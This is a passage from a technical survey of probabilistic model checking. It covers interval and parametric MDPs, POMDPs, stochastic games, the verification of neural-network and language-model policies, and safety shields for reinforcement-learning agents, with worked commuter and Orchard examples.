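A decision tree is often easier to read. It consists of tests, such as "are more than two apples left?", and each branch ends in an action. Volk and colleagues name two tools that work with Storm. dtControl takes a finished strategy and uses heuristics to learn a small tree for it. dtMAP, part of the synthesis tool PAYNT, searches for the smallest possible tree.

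For Orchard, the default result was a tree with 15 layers, which is hardly more readable than the list. Volk and colleagues give two reasons:

- **The tests were unsuitable.** A good player wants to know which tree has the most fruit. Tests that compare one variable with a number can express this only by going through the cases: four apples and at most three cherries, three apples and at most two cherries, and so on.
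- **The strategy contained arbitrary choices.** Storm breaks ties without regard to simplicity, and a tree that reproduces the strategy has to reproduce every one of these choices.

In the small game, the choice between equally good actions affects the size of the decision tree. When both fruit trees have fruit, one optimal strategy tests only whether two apples are left. It takes an apple if so and a cherry otherwise. Another optimal strategy differs only when each fruit tree has one piece left. It then takes an apple if the raven is one step away and a cherry if it is two steps away. Both strategies have the same chance of winning, but the second needs a decision tree with three tests.

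The full game required fixing both problems. Volk and colleagues added a test for each kind of fruit that checks whether its tree has the most fruit left. They then had PAYNT search all strategies for one that was good enough and had a small decision tree, instead of compressing the strategy from Storm. Within a minute, the search found a decision tree that amounts to always taking the fruit with the most left.

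A tree is itself a strategy, so the user can fix it in the MDP and compute its exact chance of winning. This is especially useful if the tree only approximates the original strategy.

### Checking a trained neural network

A reinforcement learning agent often stores its strategy in a neural network that maps each state to an action. The network may have thousands of parameters, but building the induced chain requires only its output in each reachable state.

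*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects trained agents to Storm. The tool passes the initial state to the agent's neural network, adds the possible successors of the chosen action to a Markov chain, and repeats this for every new state. Storm then checks the finished chain. The chain includes only states that the trained agent can reach, and a larger network only makes each call slower. Methods that analyse the network's layers directly can handle continuous states, but they scale poorly to large networks.

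Some learned strategies are stochastic, which means that the network outputs a probability for each action. COOL-MC originally handled them by always taking the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action with a positive probability and weight its outcomes accordingly. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

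$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

Suppose the commuter from the first example drives with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7 whenever they are at home. Each step from home leads to work with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.38 = 0.536$ and leaves them at home with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. They eventually get to work with probability $0.536/0.58$, or about 0.924. Analyzing only the most likely action would give 0.95, the value for always waiting.

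The difference can be much larger. Gross and Spieker trained agents on three simple games and compared the two methods:

| Game and event | Most likely action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) |
| Avoidance: collide in fewer than 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |

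The result in the last row is expected because, in a finite chain, a collision that remains possible from every state eventually happens with probability 1, however unlikely it is in each step. In such cases, the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps is more informative. For example, an agent with a 0.001 chance of colliding in each step has about a 0.095 chance of colliding within 100 steps.

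In these three tests, the stochastic strategies could reach every state of the MDP, so building only the reachable part did not reduce the number of states. The two larger chains took about 22 minutes each, nearly all of it spent on construction, while the full MDPs without the network took at most two seconds. The method also requires finite sets of states and actions, and a strategy without memory.

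### Language models as strategies

A language model can replace the network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state in a prompt, ask for an action, and extract the action from the reply. They fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same reply. The verification result applies to the combination of language model, prompt, seed and the program that reads the reply, because changing any of these can produce a different strategy.

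The experiments used five small open models on three tasks. The finished chains had between 4 and 691 states, and generating replies took most of the time. One reasoning model took more than four hours for a chain with 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on another task.

One task, Frozen Lake, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. Four of the models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained agent. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but its chain had only four states and the goal is six moves from the start, so it could never get there. A second query for the probability of reaching the goal would have returned 0. Always trying to move up would produce exactly the four states and ten transitions in this chain, because it keeps the agent in the top row.

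The language models tested were far weaker than current ones, so these scores are weak evidence of what language models can do today. The method still requires a small MDP and a separate reply for every state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to generated text instead, representing the possible outputs as a Markov chain in the PRISM language.

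### Markov chains fitted to agent traces

Many language-model agents browse websites, write software or use other tools, and nobody has an MDP of these environments. The agents' next actions also depend on their memory of earlier steps as well as the current situation. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate a Markov chain from traces (records of an agent's runs) by grouping similar situations into abstract states and counting how often each state follows another.

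*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot in a simulator, these include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. In the data for one fitted Markov chain, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, so the chain gives that step a probability of about 0.17. PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each state with a query of the form `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`.

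Wang and colleagues fitted each chain to only 30 traces, but the estimates were still useful for warning the robot's language model about risky situations. Unsafe outcomes fell from 41% to 14% of runs, while completed tasks fell from 59% to 48%. They also measured false alarms in a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. A monitor that raised an alarm when the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.3 gave no false alarms. With a limit of 0.5, it raised an alarm in 75% of the safe scenarios, and with 0.7, in all of them. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the strict limits and partly to errors in the fitted chains.

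In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort an agent's steps into categories. The Alergia algorithm then built a Markov chain by merging points in the traces that tended to be followed by similar events. Two steps that look the same can remain separate states if different events tend to follow them. The researchers recorded 20 runs for each of 12 computer-security tasks. In one chain, after finding everything it needed, the agent finished immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The researchers used the chains to explain the agent's behaviour and to guide weaker models, and left probabilistic model checking for future work.

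### What a guarantee about a fitted chain is worth

A fitted chain adds nothing for the most obvious query, the probability of eventual success. Suppose every recorded run starts in the same state and ends in success or failure, and the transition probabilities are the observed frequencies. The chain's probability of eventual success then equals the fraction of recorded runs that succeeded, because the average number of visits to each state in the runs satisfies the same equations as the expected number of visits in the chain. If all of 20 runs succeed, the chain gives a probability of 1, although the data are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence.

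A chain is more useful for calculating what the pass rate doesn't show, such as the chance of success from a later state or within a step limit. But those results depend on the current abstract state containing everything relevant about the past. For example, suppose an agent solves half its tasks on the first attempt and fails the other half three times before giving up. With a single state for "attempting", 100 runs contain 200 attempts, of which 50 lead to success, 50 to giving up and 100 to another attempt. The chain correctly gives a 0.5 chance of eventual success. But it also gives a 0.5 chance after a failed attempt, when the true chance is 0, and a 0.25 chance of success on the first attempt, when the true chance is 0.5.

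In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) propose two tests for such problems. The timing test compares when successful runs finish with when the chain predicts they will. The memory test checks whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. Given enough data, both should reject the chain in the example. Neither is sufficient alone. On 15 sets of artificial traces in which the next state also depended on the previous one, the timing test accepted every chain, while the memory test rejected every one.

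Tran-Truong and Le also fitted chains to half of the traces in seven artificial data sets and compared their predictions with the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. However, a Markov chain had generated these traces, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, but not that real agents behave like one. They have yet to test the method on real traces or connect it to PRISM and Storm.

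Sampling error is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues calculated how many traces they would need for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000, but they used 30. For driving, 185 to 1,016 traces would be enough, but only under a weaker guarantee that treats transitions missing from the data as impossible. The usual way to avoid that assumption is to add one to the count of every possible transition, which can distort estimates from small samples. For example, if the agent visited a state 10 times and four next states are possible, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%.

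These calculations cover only the error from having too few traces. If an abstract state combines situations with different futures, as in the example of repeated attempts, more traces only bring the estimates closer to the wrong values. The chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, without any choices, so a model checker cannot use it to find a better strategy or the worst case. A new version of the agent or a different mix of tasks requires new traces.

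## Uncertain probabilities, hidden states and opponents

Using an MDP means assuming that every probability is known exactly, the current state is fully observable, and there is only one decision-maker. Estimating probabilities from data breaks the first assumption, unreliable sensors break the second, and competitors break the third. Richer models can handle these cases, but their results mean something different and usually take longer to compute.

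### Probabilities known only within bounds

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. It represents the set of all ordinary MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within these bounds and add up to 1 for each action.

Researchers usually imagine that a second decision-maker, called nature, picks the numbers. In the robust reading, nature works against the strategy, and the Bellman equation becomes

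$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the distributions that the bounds allow. In the cooperative reading, nature helps the strategy, and a maximum replaces the minimum.

Suppose the commuter from the first example knows the risks of driving exactly, but has only bounds for waiting:

| Outcome of waiting | Bounds | Worst case | Best case |
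|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Still at home | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Work | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Suilen and colleagues describe how to find the worst-case probabilities by sorting the outcomes by value, lowest first. After one round of value iteration, the estimates are 0 for "stranded", 0.9 for "home" (from driving) and 1 for "work". Each outcome first receives its lower bound, which leaves 0.12 to distribute. "Stranded" gets another 0.07 and reaches its upper bound. The remaining 0.05 goes to "home", and "work" stays at 0.32. Under these probabilities, waiting has value $0.32 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.86$, so driving remains better and the robust value is 0.9. For the best case, the algorithm sorts in the opposite order. Always waiting then succeeds with probability $0.44/0.45$, or about 0.978.

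The robust value comes with a strategy that does at least this well in every MDP within the bounds. The cooperative value is only an upper limit on what any strategy could achieve with the most favourable probabilities within the bounds. Neither value applies to probabilities outside the bounds, so if the bounds come from a sample, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates.

Volk and colleagues apply this to the full Orchard game, letting the probability of each face of the die range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best chance of winning, 0.6314 with a fair die, becomes 0.4315 in the robust reading and 0.7961 in the cooperative one. They observe that this small change to the die matters much more than how the players choose their fruit.

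The robust figure is more pessimistic than it would be for any single biased die, because nature can change the bias during the game. In every position, nature gives probability 7/36 to the three worst faces and 5/36 to the other three. Once the apple tree is empty, for example, an apple is a wasted throw, so nature can make apples more likely from then on. A real die has the same bias throughout, and the best chance of winning with it must lie somewhere between the two values.

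The graph search that finds states with value 0 or 1 works as before only if every possible transition has a positive lower bound. Suppose an action reaches the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.5 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Repeating it reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever probabilities nature chooses. If the lower bound is 0 instead, nature can block the goal forever, and the robust value drops to 0.

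The same condition matters for LTL goals. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP that meets it stable. All the MDPs in a stable interval MDP have the same end components, so a model checker can find the accepting ones once and compute the robust probability of reaching them. Without stability, nature can remove transitions and change the end components, and the problem becomes a game. In the worst case, even deciding whether the robust probability is 0 or 1 then takes time doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula.

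### What robustness costs

Sorting keeps each update fast because it avoids listing the extreme distributions that the bounds allow. There can be exponentially many of these. In a family of examples from Bahmani and colleagues, an action with 21 successors has 3,879,876 of them.

The exact algorithm from Bahmani and colleagues repeatedly fixes nature's probabilities, solves the resulting ordinary MDP for the decision-maker, and sorts again using the new values. If it starts with the best case for the commuter, always waiting is optimal, with value 0.978. Sorting for the worst case then gives the probabilities 0.08, 0.60 and 0.32, for which driving is optimal, with value 0.9. The next sort changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. On one model with 1,600 states, it settled after about five passes. Their tests also included drone and spacecraft models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

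*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents a strongly polynomial algorithm for interval MDPs with discounted rewards and a fixed discount factor. These results depend on the probabilities for each state and action varying independently of the others. If constraints link the probabilities in different states, even evaluating a fixed strategy can be NP-hard, as Suilen and colleagues explain, and the best strategy may need memory and randomisation.

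### Parametric models

A parametric MDP keeps such links by expressing probabilities as formulas with shared unknowns. Suppose each wait leaves the commuter stranded with probability $q$, gets them to work with probability $0.4 - q$, and otherwise leaves them at home. Always waiting then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{0.4-q}{0.4} = 1 - 2.5\,q.$$

Driving succeeds with probability 0.9, so waiting is better exactly when $q$ is below 0.04.

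Volk and colleagues list four questions that Storm can answer about a parametric Markov chain. With "always wait" as the strategy and a required success probability of at least 0.9, they are:

- **Which value of the parameter meets the requirement?** One answer is $q = 0.02$, which gives 0.95.
- **Do all values in a region meet it?** Every $q$ from 0 to 0.03 does, since the lowest result is 0.925.
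- **Where does the requirement hold and where does it fail?** The boundary is at $q = 0.04$.
- **Does the result always rise or always fall with the parameter?** Here it falls as $q$ rises, so checking the largest $q$ in a region is enough.

The formula for the commuter is short, but such formulas usually grow very quickly. Even for the small Orchard game with 90 states, the formula for the chance of winning is very large. Storm can answer these questions without computing the formula. One method, parameter lifting, lets a second player choose an extreme value of the parameter separately in each state. This ignores the requirement that the parameter be the same in every state, so it gives bounds on the result for the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the model checker can split the region and try again.

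For a parametric MDP, the usual problem is to find parameter values for which every strategy meets a requirement. This suits a designer who can set the parameters but not the remaining choices. The reverse problem is to find a robust strategy, which must work for all allowed probabilities. According to Suilen and colleagues, finding suitable parameter values is NP-complete for a fixed number of parameters if strategies are deterministic and memoryless. With any number of parameters, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

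### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations and assigns one to each state. The strategy has access only to the observation, not the state. States with the same observation must offer the same actions, because otherwise the available actions would help reveal the state. An observation-based strategy's next action is based on the observations and actions so far, so the strategy must act the same way after any two histories with the same sequence of observations and actions.

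Suppose that on 20% of days there is a bus strike the commuter doesn't know about. On these days, each wait leaves them at home with probability 0.96 and stranded with probability 0.04. On other days, waiting has its original probabilities. The strike doesn't affect driving. The model now has two home states with the same observation.

A commuter who knew whether there was a strike would drive on strike days and always wait on other days, which succeeds with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.94$. Without this knowledge, the best strategy is to wait twice and then drive, which succeeds with probability about 0.911.

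The commuter learns something from each wait, because still being at home makes a strike more likely. A belief is a probability distribution over the states that the decision-maker could be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new belief in a state $s'$ with this observation is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')}{\sum_{t:\,o(t)=z} \sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,t)},$$

where $o(t)$ is the observation in state $t$. The commuter starts with a belief of 0.8 that the buses are running. After one wait, this falls to $0.48/(0.48+0.192)$, or about 0.714, and after two it is 0.610. At 0.714 another wait is still worthwhile, but at 0.610 driving is better.

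The belief contains everything from the past that matters for the rest of the run. We can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, called the belief MDP, in which nothing is hidden. However, the belief MDP can have infinitely many states.

### Why there is no general algorithm

Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a strategy that reaches a target with more than a given probability. Memoryless strategies are enough for this goal in an ordinary MDP, but in a POMDP extra memory can keep improving the result, and there is no general limit on how much is useful.

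This makes it possible to encode computer programs as POMDPs. The strategy has to write out a complete run of the program, one action at a time, while the hidden state determines which randomly chosen parts of this record are checked. Because the strategy can't observe which part is being checked, errors lower its chance of success. The POMDP can be designed so that a strategy exceeds a certain probability only by giving a correct record of a run that ends. An algorithm that could decide for every POMDP whether some strategy exceeds a given probability would therefore also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

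A model checker can still compute bounds by exploring part of the belief MDP. For unexplored beliefs, it can get an upper bound by assuming that the state is visible from then on, and a lower bound from the value of any simple strategy. In the strike example, driving immediately gives a lower bound of 0.9, and full information gives an upper bound of 0.94. Exploring one wait narrows the range to between 0.909 and 0.933. After five waits, even full information would bring the overall chance of success to only 0.907, which is less than the 0.911 from waiting twice and then driving, so the search can stop with the exact answer.

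The lower bound comes with a strategy that achieves it, and no observation-based strategy can exceed the upper bound. If a gap remains, the optimal value lies somewhere between them, and more exploration may or may not narrow the gap. With a step limit, only finitely many beliefs are possible, but their number can grow exponentially with the limit.

Volk and colleagues tried this on a version of Orchard in which the players see only which kinds of fruit they can still pick, not how much of each is left. The model has 22,469 states but only 546 different observations. Storm's two bounds agree at 0.6314, the same value as with full information, because the players can keep count of the fruit they pick.

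Another variant adds a player who steals some fruit at random before the game starts. This makes winning easier, but the players no longer know the starting amounts. Their best chance of winning is 0.6599, and it would be 0.6657 if they could see the trees. The bounds again agree to at least five decimal places, but the computation takes much longer than for the ordinary MDP.

### Finite-state controllers

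A finite-state controller is a strategy with a fixed number of memory states. It chooses the next action and memory state, possibly at random, based on the current memory state and observation. Limiting the memory makes the strategy easier to implement and gives the model checker a finite problem.

With one memory state, the commuter has to use the same rule every time they are at home. Suppose they drive with probability $p$. Their chance of getting to work is then

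$$0.8\cdot\frac{0.38+0.52\,p}{0.4+0.6\,p} + 0.2\cdot\frac{0.9\,p}{0.04+0.96\,p},$$

which is a parametric Markov chain with $p$ as its parameter. The best choice is $p \approx 0.41$, with a success probability of 0.905. Three memory states allow the commuter to wait twice and then drive, which achieves the optimum of 0.911. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list the translation into a parametric model among the methods that Storm supports.

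Once the controller is fixed, ordinary model checking computes its exact value. This value is a guarantee for that controller, but one with more memory might do better, and an upper bound from the belief MDP can help determine whether it would. The number of parameters grows with the number of memory states, observations and actions, so searching for a good controller can take a lot of computation even though checking one is easy.

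### Opponents who take turns

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Take the retry model, where the decision-maker in A can go directly or take a detour through B. Now let an opponent control B and choose between two actions. The original one leads to the goal with probability 0.4 and back to A with probability 0.5. The new one leads to the goal with probability 0.3, to failure with probability 0.3, and back to A with probability 0.4. The equations become

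$$V(A)=\max\{0.6,\,V(B)\}, \qquad V(B)=\min\{0.4+0.5\,V(A),\;0.3+0.4\,V(A)\}.$$

The solution is $V(A) = 0.6$ and $V(B) = 0.54$. The decision-maker should now go directly, although always taking the detour would succeed with probability 0.8 if the opponent always chose the original action.

PRISM-games computes such values and the strategies that achieve them. For a player called `p1`, the query is

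`<<p1>> Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]`

The double angle brackets can contain several players, who then act as a team against all the other players. The guarantee therefore holds whatever strategies the others follow, even if they coordinate perfectly. It can be too pessimistic if the others have goals of their own.

*Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) describes a case study on a small electricity grid shared by several households. The cost of running an appliance for one time unit equals the number of appliances currently running. If four households each run one appliance at the same time, each pays 4 units, but if they take turns, each pays 1. Under the protocol, a household runs its appliance if the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise only with an agreed probability.

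The researchers used PRISM-games to compute the electricity use a household could expect per unit of cost. They found a weakness in the protocol and corrected it by discouraging households from acting uncooperatively. If they had used a Markov chain in which every household followed the rules, they could not have tested whether households had a reason to follow them.

For reachability, both players have optimal strategies without memory or randomisation, as in an MDP. The computation is harder in theory. Deciding whether a player can guarantee a given probability is in both NP and coNP, but Kwiatkowska reported in 2016 that no polynomial algorithm was known. In practice, PRISM-games uses value iteration, taking the maximum in one team's states and the minimum in the other's.

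### Opponents who move at the same time

In a concurrent stochastic game, the players choose simultaneously, without seeing one another's current choice. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors while an opponent blocks one of them. The robot gets through an open door with probability 0.9 and a blocked one with probability 0.1. If the opponent could see the robot's choice first, the robot could guarantee a success probability of only 0.1. With simultaneous choices, it can choose a door by tossing a fair coin and succeed with probability 0.5, whichever door the opponent blocks. Optimal strategies in concurrent games may therefore need randomisation even for simple reachability.

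This makes each round of value iteration slower. In every state, PRISM-games has to solve a linear program to find the best random mix of actions, whereas a turn-based game needs only a maximum or minimum. The number of rounds can also be exponential in the worst case.

The players do not have to be enemies. If each of two robots wants to reach its own goal, the query

`<<p1:p2>>max=? (P[ F "goal1" ] + P[ F "goal2" ])`

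looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. PRISM-games chooses an equilibrium with the highest total. The guarantee is weaker than before, because a player's result can fall if another player departs from the equilibrium, even by mistake. For goals without a step limit, the tool computes approximate equilibria, in which a player could gain at most a small amount by changing strategy. The computation also takes longer, because the algorithm of Kwiatkowska and colleagues has to find all the equilibria of a small game in every state and every round.

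*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to games whose probabilities are given as intervals. If two players have opposite goals, the opponent can be modelled as also choosing the probabilities within those intervals, and running times are similar to those for games with exact probabilities. Equilibria are more difficult because a robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for all probabilities within the intervals. The paper shows that one may not exist, even if every game with exact probabilities in that range has an equilibrium.

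## Building a shield that judges one action at a time

A strategy that a model checker computes or checks is fixed before anyone uses it. A learning agent's strategy keeps changing while the agent acts, so nobody can check every version in advance. A shield can still protect such an agent because it works for any strategy. The simplest shields use only the current state and the agent's proposed action.

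### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passing it on to the environment if it is allowed and replacing it if it is forbidden. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

Suppose a shield does not allow the commuter in the first example to drive. A pre-shield would offer them only the option of waiting, while a post-shield would let them choose to drive and then replace that choice with waiting.

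A pre-shield requires an agent that can choose from a list that changes from state to state. A post-shield works with any agent, even a finished program that nobody can modify, but someone has to decide what replaces a forbidden action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

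Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield built from a post-shield offers exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A post-shield built from a pre-shield replaces any choice that the pre-shield would not offer. If the agent chooses at random, the replacement keeps only the safest actions and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A commuter who drives with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7 would then always wait. Both kinds of shield can therefore enforce the same rule, although the shield's position affects how the agent learns.

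### The classical shield

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state. Building it requires the set $W$ of states from which some strategy can avoid the bad states with certainty. These are the states whose lowest probability of reaching a bad state is 0, so the usual graph search finds them. The search removes the bad states, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action can lead to a removed state. The remaining states form $W$, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in $W$.

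Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes a valve, and the tank must neither run dry nor reach its capacity of 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

Opening the valve at 95 litres looks harmless, but the agent can't close it again for three seconds, and by then the tank may have overflowed. The computation finds this by working backwards. In whole litres, the highest levels that remain in $W$ are:

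| Situation | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| Valve must stay open for one more second | 97 |
| Valve must stay open for two more seconds | 95 |
| Agent is about to open the valve | 93 |

The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by up to 3 litres before the agent can open it again, so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or more.

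The three-second rule depends on the past, so the model has to include an automaton that tracks it, as for LTL goals. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the combined model as a game with 602 states in which the environment picks any possible outcome. The game doesn't use probabilities, so the modeller only has to know which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

### Why the classical shield is safe and never interferes needlessly

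The classical shield has two guarantees, and the proofs are short.

**Every shielded agent is safe.** Each state in $W$ has an action whose outcomes all stay in $W$, since otherwise the computation would have removed the state. The shield can therefore always allow at least one action. A run that starts in $W$ and uses only allowed actions stays in $W$ forever, and $W$ contains no bad states.

**The shield never changes a safe strategy.** Suppose a strategy can reach some state and take a blocked action there. This action can lead to a state $t$ outside $W$. The computation removed $t$ because every action in $t$ can lead to a bad state or to a state it had removed earlier, for which the same holds. So whatever the strategy does after $t$, it has some chance of reaching a bad state and was therefore not safe.

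Heck and colleagues call the second property strong permissiveness, where permissiveness is how much of an agent's behaviour a shield leaves unchanged. A shield with both properties can't be improved, because allowing more would let some agent reach a bad state and allowing less would interfere with an agent that was already safe.

Like any shield, this one is safe only if its model includes every danger. If the model includes an outcome that can't occur, the shield remains safe but may block harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this unnecessary blocking because their shield uses a rough model of the environment. They prove that no shield based on the same model could block less and still be safe. For every blocked action, there is an MDP that fits both the model and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove.

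### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the shield on the tank and on three other kinds of problem:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent.
- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without crashing into a wall.
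- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. While it had enough oxygen, it was not allowed to surface before it had picked up a diver.

Each shield for the grid worlds and the car took between 0.6 and 2 seconds to compute, and the tank's took less than a second. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The shielded agent followed both rules and scored about as well as before.

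These shields could be small because they covered only what mattered for safety. The car's shield, for example, tracked only which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

### The δ-shield

Both driving and waiting can leave the commuter stranded, so the computation removes the home state from $W$ and the classical shield has no action to allow. Heck and colleagues extend the shield to such cases by allowing the actions with the lowest risk, which here means waiting. But this rules out driving even for a commuter who would accept a slightly higher risk.

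Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that tolerates some extra risk. They published a later version in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Let $r(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$. A model checker computes it for all states with the query `Pmin=? [ F "bad" ]`. The risk of an action is then the average over its outcomes,

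$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,r(s'),$$

which is the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le r(s).$$

A higher $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. With $\delta = 0$, it allows every action; with $\delta = 0.5$, it allows actions at most twice as risky as the safest one; and with $\delta = 1$, it allows only the safest actions. At home, the commuter's lowest risk is 0.05 and driving has a risk of 0.1, so the shield allows driving if $\delta$ is at most 0.5.

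The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action it can take. The shield only needs a table of risks, which the model checker computes once, so the user can change $\delta$ while the agent is running. When an agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower $\delta$ a little, which allows more actions, and restore it once the agent is making progress again.

The limit is relative because the unavoidable risk differs from state to state. With an absolute limit, the shield might allow nothing in a dangerous state. Pranger and Könighofer describe how Tempest, a tool for building shields on top of Storm, allows every action whose risk is below an absolute limit and, if there is none, the least risky actions. With a limit of 0.04, the commuter could still wait, although waiting has a risk of 0.05. PRISM can compute the same risks, but it has no built-in way to export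 a strategy that allows several actions in one state, as a shield requires.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first counted how often each ghost moved in each direction in small mazes, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They used these frequencies as the probabilities in an MDP.

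The MDP left out the dots, which affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. For the classic maze, this reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. That was still too many to solve at once, so Storm computed the risks separately for each decision, over only the next ten steps.

The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point per step and 500 for getting caught. These are the averages over 300 training games:

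| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In the largest maze, the shield still raised the score because it often rescued Pac-Man, but the agent never cleared the maze. On a single processor core, computing the shield took about 10 minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest.

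In the second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. All of them had to pass through a crowded area near the exit, so Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to it. Without a shield, the forklift delivered everything in 16% of the runs. This rose to 31% with two shielded crossings and to 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

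The results show that the δ-shield can prevent many accidents, but not that it keeps the probability of an accident below a chosen limit.

### Small risks that add up

Heck and colleagues use a three-step example to show that the δ-shield can't guarantee such a limit. In the first two steps, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always leads to the next step. The risky one leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next step. In the third step, the agent has no choice and reaches a bad state with probability 0.1.

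An agent that always plays safe has a total risk of 0.1. One risky action raises this to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and two raise it to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. The safety threshold is the largest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state. If it is 0.2, the agent can take one risky action but not both.

In each of the first two steps, the lowest possible risk is 0.1, and the risky action has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The δ-shield therefore treats both steps alike:

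| $\delta$ | Test for the risky action | Decision in both steps | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.095 \le 0.1$ | Allow | 0.271 |
| 0.6 | $0.6 \times 0.19 = 0.114 > 0.1$ | Block | 0.1 |

The first setting lets the agent exceed the threshold, and the second blocks a risk that the agent could take while staying within it. No other value of $\delta$ helps, because the decision changes at the same value, about 0.526, in both steps. An absolute limit on each action has the same problem. A limit of 0.2 allows both risky actions, and any limit below 0.19 blocks both.

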